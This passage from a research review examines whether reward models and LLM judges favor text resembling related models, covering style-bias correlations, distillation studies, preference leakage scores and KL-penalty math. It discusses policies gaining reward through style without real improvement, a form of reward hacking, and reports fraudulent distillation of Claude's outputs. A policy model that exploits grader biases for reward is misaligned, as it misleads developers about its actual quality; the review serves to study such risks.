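| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Mean, ignoring sign | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

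For all five reward models, scores had their highest correlation with how typical a text was of Qwen2.5-7B. Text more typical of Llama 2 scored lower with the three Skywork models but higher with DeBERTa. A negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model penalizes a style, because typicality is measured relative to the rest of the panel, so a strong positive correlation for one model tends to lower the others.

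The correlations do not follow model families. The smaller of the two Qwen-based reward models has its highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B and its lowest with Qwen2.5-0.5B, though both belong to the same generation of the same family. No reward model has its highest correlation with its own base model. The base ranks second for the two Llama-based reward models (Llama-3.1-8B) and fourth for the larger Qwen-based one (Qwen3-8B), while the smaller Qwen-based one has a slightly negative correlation with its base. This is some evidence against the scenario Fein and colleagues warn about, in which a policy gets inflated reward because it shares a base model with its grader.

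The effects are mostly small. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with typicality. That is about 1% on average. Fein and colleagues put it at 4 to 16% for the individual models with the strongest correlations, though the largest correlation, 0.37, gives 14%. With 4,800 responses, even a correlation of about 0.03 is statistically significant, so significance here is little evidence that an effect is important.

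Selection can amplify a small correlation, though. Suppose reward and typicality both follow a normal distribution and a developer keeps the highest-reward response out of 64 for each prompt. The chosen responses would be about 0.2 standard deviations more typical of the favored model than an average response if the correlation were 0.1, and almost 0.9 if it were 0.37. This assumes that the correlation holds among responses to the same prompt, which the study didn't measure.

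### What else could produce the correlation

Fein and colleagues pooled the responses to all 2,400 prompts, but reward scores are only comparable within a prompt. If a reward model tends to give high scores to answers about programming, whatever their style, and Qwen2.5-7B predicts code better than the rest of the panel, the pooled data would show a correlation. That correlation would not affect best-of-N selection or GRPO, which only compare responses to the same prompt. The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations can be large. In the paper's results on length, which used another set of prompts, the average absolute correlation with reward was 0.316 in the pooled data and only 0.10 within prompts. The paper makes no such comparison for style, although its data would allow a rough one because each prompt came with two responses.

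The analysis also doesn't control for quality. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will give the correct answer a higher probability than a model that has learned it is Sydney. Text typical of a capable model may therefore be better text that deserves its reward. Awuni and colleagues' likelihood result for judges is ambiguous in the same way. Several rows of the table fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B does better than a much smaller model from the same family, and Llama 3.1 does better than Llama 2 with four of the five reward models.

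Two other results fit the quality explanation less well. Gemma-3-12B is one of the newest and largest models in the panel, but its correlations are all close to zero or slightly negative. DeBERTa gave more reward to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, yet it scored only 26.4% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the main task is to pick the one good answer out of four and guessing would score 25%. With a score that low, DeBERTa is unlikely to favor this text for its quality alone. DeBERTa also rewards length heavily, so it might favor the text for that reason. Dividing by bytes puts long and short responses on the same scale, but typicality can still vary with length.

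Fein and colleagues still found significant correlations when they changed the correlation type, the panel's averaging method, the unit of length and the models in the panel. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an artifact of the formula, but they don't address quality or pooling. The researchers also class sensitivity to style as a bias that a simple linear correction cannot remove, because it is entangled with content.

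The panel includes no closed models. The measure requires the probability of every token in a given text, and Fein and colleagues could not get these probabilities from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They think it plausible that reward models respond to those models' styles too, since both companies' outputs are common in preference data. If so, outsiders may be unable to measure the favored style that matters most in practice this way.

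### Changing one feature at a time

A preference for style is easier to separate from a preference for quality when the two responses have nearly the same content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features, using 100 questions for each: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote it again to remove the feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, a general preference for GPT's writing should also largely cancel out.

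Skew is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the version with a given feature higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the grader's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. Across five features, four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The average covers large differences. Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%. In the votes that Frick and colleagues studied, by contrast, people usually picked the longer answer. People mostly don't want extra length that is meant to add nothing, so they probably like long answers for the content that tends to come with them.

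Reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The models didn't favor jargon outright, but they failed to penalize it as people did. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, about what two unrelated sets of choices would produce. For structure, reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The miscalibration rate was also the lowest of the five, at around 15%, so most of the reward for structure matches what readers want.

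People chose the flattering version in about 50% of pairs. The reward models chose it slightly less often, while three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it in roughly 75 to 85%. Training a policy on a judge's choices would therefore reward flattery more than training it against these reward models.

Some of the rewrites change content as well as style. The vague versions replace a few specific claims with many general ones, so the high miscalibration for vagueness is not evidence about style. Even the sample rewrite for length adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Part of the miscalibration also comes from noise in the human choices. Agreement between the three raters ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness.

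### Bold text, lists and emojis

Format is easier than tone to change without changing anything else. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses containing a given feature from seven open models, removed the feature, and asked graders to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

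| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. That is too strict for lists, because the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study often chose the structured version, and there were no human ratings of these pairs to compare with. But it is hard to believe that removing bold type makes an answer worse in 98% of cases. For emojis, the difference between graders is more informative than any single figure. The version with emojis won 97% of the time with one grader and 15% with another, so at least one of them does not match readers' preferences.

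These features also vary between model families. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemma models use more emojis than Llama and Mistral models, so a grader that rewards emojis will favor Gemma's text even if it has no representation of Gemma as a family. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found, that a Skywork critic strongly overrated a Gemma model that had received extra preference training.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked eight models by the scores of a Llama-based reward model, then by the scores of a version trained not to reward bold text and lists. All four Llama-based models fell, by one to three places. The other four, which included two Claude models and a version of GPT-4, all rose. Part of the first reward model's preference for Llama-based models had therefore come from formatting, which any other model could copy. The sample is small, and some of the lost reward may have been for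 lists that helped readers. Even with the retrained version, a small Llama-based model still ranked above the GPT-4 version, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the reward model's tendency to favor its own family.

Reward models can evidently judge content as well as style, at least when style differs little. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether they can pick the response that meets a particular user's criteria. Classifiers that saw only stylistic features distinguished good responses from bad with at most 65% accuracy, and the reward models' preferences persisted when the researchers paraphrased the responses. However, the benchmark does not set style against content, and a policy in training can change either.

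*RMGAP* (2026) uses prompts that call for different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. A grader that judged how well the style suited the request would change its choice with the prompt. Two of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored 68% and 70% on average, so they adapt to the request only part of the time. Some of the failures may come from a fixed preference for one style and others from misreading the prompt.

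### Where the bias could come from

A reward model could learn from its preference data to favor one model's writing. Fein and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Gemma outputs are common in widely used preference datasets. But a reward model learns nothing from a habit that appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses, so the favored model's answers must also be preferred more often than they are rejected, though this may be because they are better answers.

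Small imbalances in preference data seem to be enough to teach a reward model to favor a style. In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On their controlled pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect experimentally by removing all responses with lists from a preference dataset, then adding pairs, equal to 0.7% of the data, in which a response with a list beat the same response without it. The resulting reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time, up from 51%. However, nothing in the filtered data favored plain text over lists, so the same number of pairs would probably have a smaller effect in an ordinary dataset.

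Preference data can't fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it cannot have learned that model's style from examples. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B resembles older models whose answers were in the data. Or Qwen2.5-7B's own training may have moved it toward text that graders reward.

The other possible source is the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these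 words, even before post-training.

To rule out differences in data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs mostly removed it, but the gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two remained. So a reward model can keep traits of its base model through preference training, and many reward models may share those traits because they have the same base. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that Llama 3 models were the base for half of the top 30 entries on a leading reward model benchmark in December 2024.

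Changing "freedom" to "love" changes what the answer claims, so by the rewriting test it is a difference in content, not style. If a grader prefers freedom, a policy could earn the reward by adopting that value in any style, but it would gain nothing from that preference by copying Llama's headings and sentence rhythm. One-word answers also leave almost no room for layout or tone. Christian and colleagues suggest that preference training deals effectively with style and tone while leaving values in place, which would make style less likely to be inherited. One of their results hints at the opposite, because when they compared Llama and Gemma on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the token that most distinguished Gemma was the marker for bold text, not "Love". But that is a difference between the language models, and the study doesn't show that reward models inherit it.

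*RewardBench 2* reports training Tulu 3, an open model, with 17 different reward models using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Reward models that shared the policy's starting point mostly worked well. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy's benchmark scores, even when they ranked near the top as graders. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may explain part of the weaker results. For example, a mismatched reward model might push the policy toward an unfamiliar style at the expense of better answers. It might also be less accurate on responses unlike those its base model writes. The experiment measured benchmark scores but not the policy's style, so it does not show which explanation is right.

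## Distillation: copying a teacher's manner and being graded by its relatives

Distillation trains a student on its teacher's text, and researchers have clear evidence that students copy its style (premise 3). It is harder to tell whether a student gains reward without getting better (premise 4), because many students also learn real skills from their teachers.

### Early students of ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many developers trained open models on its answers, and some reported nearly matching it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such reports by training their own students, which were GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's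 on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students' writing style, however, had changed a great deal. The last column of the table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling for how closely any model could match ChatGPT.

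| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a student answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

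This comes close to premise 4, with people as the graders. Some of the high ratings were deserved, though, because the students stayed on task and wrote less toxic text than the original LLaMA models, which often failed to follow instructions at all. GPT-4's ratings as a judge showed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. They could not reveal much about family preference, because every comparison was between a student and ChatGPT itself, and a bias toward ChatGPT's style would have helped both.

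Narrow imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions. When they trained LLaMA 13B on those alone, its score on the benchmark rose from 20 to 27, more than half of the way to ChatGPT's. Part of that rise may come from format, because the benchmark counts only exact matches and the new training answers were very short. Exact matching may also have exaggerated the earlier drop, because conversational training teaches a model to answer in full sentences.

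### Students that gained real ability

Newer students have learned much more, especially when they train on a teacher's written-out reasoning. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded molecule, so a confident tone can't raise the score. The teacher, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3, wrote out its reasoning for 40,000 reactions. Training on this reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. The 27-billion-parameter student rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, surpassing Kimi K3's 57.4%.

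The larger student may not be better at chemistry than Kimi K3, which was given the recorded product when it wrote the training examples but not when it was tested. The dataset also often omits the reagent that drives a reaction. In those cases, Kimi K3 usually predicted that nothing would happen, while the students had learned from the examples how the dataset records these reactions. Even so, the gain is on the task itself, and imitating style alone could not have produced it.

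The smaller student's style also moved toward the teacher's. Before training, the student used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every piece of reasoning. Such phrases appeared in 11% of the teacher's examples, and after training the student used them in 13% of its reasoning. When Aneesh and colleagues asked the trained student to consider alternatives, it used them 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

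The teacher's brevity probably helped the larger student. Before training, fewer than half of its attempts reached an answer within the length limit, and afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens. The gain came partly from a change in style, but it wasn't reward hacking, because a model that finishes its answers is more useful. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as its teacher, and similarly suggests that the teacher's manner of reasoning is itself more effective. In reasoning tasks, manner and ability may not be fully separable.

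Students can also pick up a teacher's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers gave teachers opposing opinions, had them produce ordinary task data with no opinion questions, and trained three small models on it. The students' opinions shifted toward their teachers' in every combination tested. A grader related to the teacher might therefore favor a student for the opinions in its answers, even if the student's style has not changed.

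*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces what a student took from its teacher by comparing the probability of each sentence in the student's reasoning under the teacher and under the student before and after training. A sentence that was likely under the teacher but unlikely under the original student probably came from distillation. The method locates the teacher's influence but does not separate style from content.

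### Which tokens the teacher changes

Some forms of distillation make it possible to measure how much of the training signal concerns style. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher assigns a probability to each of its tokens. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does. In self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also has a worked solution in its prompt. For token $y_t$ of a response to question $x$, with solution $y^*$, the signal is

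$$e_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The two terms come from the same model, so the difference between them is due entirely to the solution. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorted tokens into task tokens, such as numerals and operators, and style tokens, such as "Therefore", "Wait" and paragraph breaks. Seeing the solution affected style tokens more, although one would expect a solution to a mathematics problem to affect mainly numbers and symbols. The average size of $e_t$ was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens, which means that the solution typically changed a style token's probability by a factor of about 1.30 and a task token's by about 1.09.

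Pan and colleagues explain that a model given the solution writes more briefly, sounds more assertive, and hedges less. A student trained to match it learns to sound as if it knew the answer. But their category of style is broad. It includes "Wait", which can begin a check that changes the result, so deleting both the word and the check would change the content of the response.

The style-heavy signal lowered accuracy. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used the self-distillation signal to adjust how much each token counted. The model averaged 74.8% on three mathematics tests, slightly below its 75.5% before training, while GRPO without the extra signal reached 77.0%. The researchers then gave the teacher an incorrect solution in an otherwise identical prompt, computed the same signal and subtracted it from the first. This mostly cancels the changes in style that any solution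 would cause, leaving more of what distinguishes a correct solution from a wrong one. With this correction, the average rose to 78.4%.

Differences in style can also hinder learning when the teacher is another model. Pan and colleagues distilled two teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which averaged 5.1% on the same tests before distillation. One teacher, an instruction-tuned Qwen model, averaged 34.9%. The other averaged 32.5% but wrote more like the student because it had received only light training in mathematics. The student scored 15.7% after learning from the instruction-tuned teacher and 20.7% after learning from the other. The instruction-tuned teacher differed from the student most on words such as "Thus" and on paragraph breaks, while the other teacher differed most on digits, symbols and mathematical terms.

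This comparison covers only one pair of teachers, and they differ in more than style. Both students also at least tripled their scores, so even the student with the less well-matched teacher learned a good deal of mathematics. The result suggests that copying a distant style can displace some learning, which is a weaker claim than premise 4.

Other researchers have begun to study how well a teacher's reasoning suits a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which the student receives the first part of a correct solution and tries to finish it, on the view that a solution it can't continue may be poor training material. *TraceForge* (2026) uses a model to generate reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Its comparisons show differences in performance but don't separate the effect of family style from other differences in training.

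### Students graded by their own teacher

None of these experiments rewarded a student for resembling its teacher. That happens when a developer generates training data with one model and then uses the same model, or a relative, as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Preference Leakage*. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers. Both students were base models without instruction training, which reduced the chance that they had already learned another model's style.

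The trained students competed in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard, with 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 questions. Consider student A, whose teacher is judge A, and student B, whose teacher is judge B. Let $W_{AA}$ be the share of contests that student A wins under judge A, and $W_{AB}$ the share it wins under judge B. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right], \qquad \bar{W}_A = \frac{W_{AA} + W_{AB}}{2}$$

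with $\bar{W}_B$ defined in the same way for student B.

Suppose student A wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge. Its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, so the first term is 10/50, or 20%. If there are no ties, student B also wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, so the second term and the score are also 20%. When two students are about equally good, the score is therefore close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points. In one real case, the Mistral student of GPT-4o beat the Mistral student of Gemini in 55.1% of contests under GPT-4o and 36.8% under Gemini, which is a gap of 18.3 points and gives a score of 18.4%.

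Each judge evaluates the same candidates, as in the comparison by Awuni and colleagues, so a difference in quality between the students alone cannot produce the score. The table gives the average over both benchmarks and includes later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
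| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

When Li and colleagues resampled the Arena-Hard questions, only GPT-4o and Llama, of the three original pairs, had scores indistinguishable from zero. A score near zero can mean that neither judge favors its own student, or that both favor the same student by the same amount, so the bias cancels. Labels from three human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval questions help a little in telling these apart. Compared with these labels, Gemini had the strongest bias toward its students, GPT-4o had a weaker one and Llama had the least.

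How much a judge favors its student seems to depend on the other student in the contest, since a fixed bias for each judge doesn't fit the scores. If the biases were fixed, the first three published Mistral results, which don't include Claude, would imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Claude's bias would then have to be −8 points in its pair with Gemini and +7 in its pair with GPT-4o.

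### Closer and more distant relationships

Li and colleagues varied the link between judge and training data, using Mistral students and the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge was connected to the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the answers, to new prompts | 22.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote the answers, to the same prompts | 19.3% |
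| A model from the judge's series wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote the answers | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between two responses for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The bias was almost as strong after a second round of distillation. A developer could therefore train on data from an open model without knowing that the model had learned from GPT-4o, and still benefit from the bias when GPT-4o is the judge.

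Belonging to the same model family mattered much less than having written the data. The drop to 2.8% for a different series may overstate the difference, because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker. A judge that chooses more randomly gives both students a win rate closer to 50%, which lowers the score regardless of the judge's bias.

The DPO result is the most relevant to training with a grader. Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written text, then used the teachers only to choose between responses. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. This is weak evidence of an effect, because rewording the judges' instructions alone moved the main Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. Choosing between two responses also gives a grader little opportunity to select for style. Training with many scores per prompt gives it more,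 and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how a judge's scores can pass hidden traits to a student.

Mixing in other training data reduced the leakage without eliminating it. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's data with answers from people or from a range of other models, keeping the total at 30,000. From 10% of the data upward, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students generally had higher scores. Among Llama 3 models, the score was 26.8% with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% with 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because small models mostly learn the surface features that recur throughout the data. The trend is uneven, though, and a mid-sized model had the highest score in the Qwen2.5 series.

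### What the judges respond to

The judges could not identify responses from their students, the models trained on their data. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a response came from its student, and also to pick its student's response out of two. Accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 53.2%, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained as a classifier, identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance.

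The comparison is partly unfair, because the classifier learned from thousands of labeled responses and the judges had none. But it does show that the students' text contains consistent traces of their teachers. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses such traces, including inherited vocabulary and response templates, to score how similar distillation has made AI agents that use software tools. A judge can respond to these traces without being able to tell which model they came from, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a model is a poor test of whether it favors that model.

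To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' responses before judging, removing one kind of feature at a time while trying to keep the content the same. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original tone and sentence rhythm, 9.8% without the original format and 11.2% without the original wording. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively.

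This is the most direct evidence that related judges reward style (premise 2) in distilled students, but it has a serious weakness. Nobody checked whether the rewritten answers were as good as the originals, and a rewriter can correct mistakes, introduce new ones or drop details. Li and colleagues also did not include a control in which Qwen3-8B rewrote the responses without trying to remove anything. Any rewriting makes the students' answers more alike because it puts them all in Qwen's words, which might explain why three different instructions had such similar effects on the first pair. Even if we accept the figures, about half of the leakage remains in one pair and most of it in the other. Shared values, shared mistakes or features that the rewriter missed could account for what remains.

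Leakage also varied by type of question. It was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, which fits the idea that judges rely more on style when no answer is clearly right. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states that leakage is more significant for objective questions, which contradicts the results and the surrounding text.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, with their rankings by human votes. Three Vicuna models, which developers had trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher under GPT-4. With only three related models, a difference this small could easily be chance.

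A small independent check found no evidence that judges favor related models. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained a Qwen and a Granite model to coach dental hygiene students, using examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote. If a Claude judge favored models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 3,800. None of the seven measures showed this rise for both models. The Qwen and Granite judges also did not detectably favor models from their own families.

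This check could have missed a real effect. The training sets of every size came from Claude, so even the students trained on 1,000 examples may already have copied its style, and DeShong and colleagues trained no students on another teacher's outputs for comparison. They also describe the GPT judge as an outlier on several measures. The judges scored one response at a time, and Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference in that format than in direct comparisons.

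### Attempts to remove the bias

Li and colleagues tested several remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, using pairs of answers that people had already judged. To calculate what they called error bias, they took the pairs where people preferred the other model's answer to the related model's, and found the share in which GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's. They then subtracted the share of mistakes in the opposite direction. Zero means the judge's mistakes favor neither model.

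The judge's bias started at 17.8 percentage points. Telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce it (18.3), and asking it to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. Paraphrasing, which should help if style is the cause, did not reduce it either (18.7). This fits poorly with the rewriting experiment, where changing the surface of the answers reduced leakage in two of the three pairs. Applying a single overall correction to the judge's scores raised the bias to 20.7. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from estimating the bias separately for each kind of situation from a set of similar examples.

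The paper describes these pairs inconsistently. According to the main text, one answer comes from a GPT-4-related student such as Vicuna. According to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and the student wrote the other, and the test measures GPT-4's advantage. If the appendix is right, the result mostly concerns a judge's preference for its own answers.

A simpler remedy is to keep related models out of the evaluation. *CoEval* (2026) requires every judge to come from a different company than the model being tested. This prevents a model from grading its own family, but a Mistral model distilled from GPT-4o could still have GPT-4o as its judge. To prevent that, the rule would also have to exclude the model's teachers and their teachers, which developers often don't disclose.

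Another option is to use separate judges for training and testing, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does for models that rank search results. A large model trained on one judge's ratings scored 0.577 out of 1 on a ranking measure under an independent judge, while a smaller model distilled from it scored 0.771. The paper proposes that the large model had learned quirks of the first judge that the smaller one lacked the capacity to copy. If so, distillation can sometimes filter out a grader's biases instead of passing them on. But Li and colleagues found that smaller students tended to show more leakage, so size alone doesn't predict which will happen.

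### Claude as a teacher and a grader

Commercial developers may already be using one model as both teacher and grader. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the activity Anthropic describes involved reasoning, programming and software tools. DeepSeek, which accounted for more than 150,000 of the exchanges, also gave Claude grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Its prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would supply training data for distillation.

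A model trained on Claude's text and then rewarded by Claude would be like the students in Li and colleagues' experiments, with the related judge inside the training process. Anthropic does not report which models used the data or how much of their training it made up. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the leakage depended on that share. Anthropic's account also does not mention style. The grading tasks used rubrics, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favor related models even when grading against fixed criteria.

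The accusations come from companies with a commercial interest, and Anthropic uses its account to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect model outputs. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune that the industry has argued for years about where normal practice ends and fraud begins.

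Much distillation is legitimate. Anthropic points out that leading developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If a developer also uses the large model to grade the small one, the small model comes from the same family as its grader and was trained on the grader's outputs.

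## Whether reinforcement learning moves a policy toward the favored style

Reinforcement learning can move a policy toward a style only if that style already appears in some of the policy's responses. For premise 3 to hold, the extra reward for the style must also outweigh the KL penalty. Distillation differs because it pulls a student toward its teacher's style whether or not a grader rewards that style.

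### What the KL penalty permits

Suppose a developer could choose any policy at all, without the limits of a real network or a finite training run. The policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the training objective shows why:

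$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the last term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula, so it also describes DPO's target.

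Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of two styles of equal quality. It uses the favored style 10% of the time, and the grader scores that style 0.2 higher. This bias is slight, since by the Bradley-Terry formula the grader would prefer the favored style in only about 55% of otherwise equal pairs. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio of the favored style's probability to the other style's grows by a factor of $\exp(2)$, about 7.4. The favored style's share becomes 0.74/(0.74 + 0.90), or about 45%. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the factor is $\exp(10)$, about 22,000, and the share exceeds 99.9%.

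| Starting share of the favored style | Share at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Share at the optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows why earlier distillation matters, since no bonus can raise a share of zero. A language model gives every text some probability, but training can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. If a style appears in one response in a million, a run of 20,000 responses has about a 2% chance of including it. A student that has already copied its teacher's style is in the top row or above it. A policy might also pick up a style piece by piece. Even if it almost never writes a whole response like another model, it may sometimes open with a direct answer or add a bold heading, and training can reinforce each of those habits separately.

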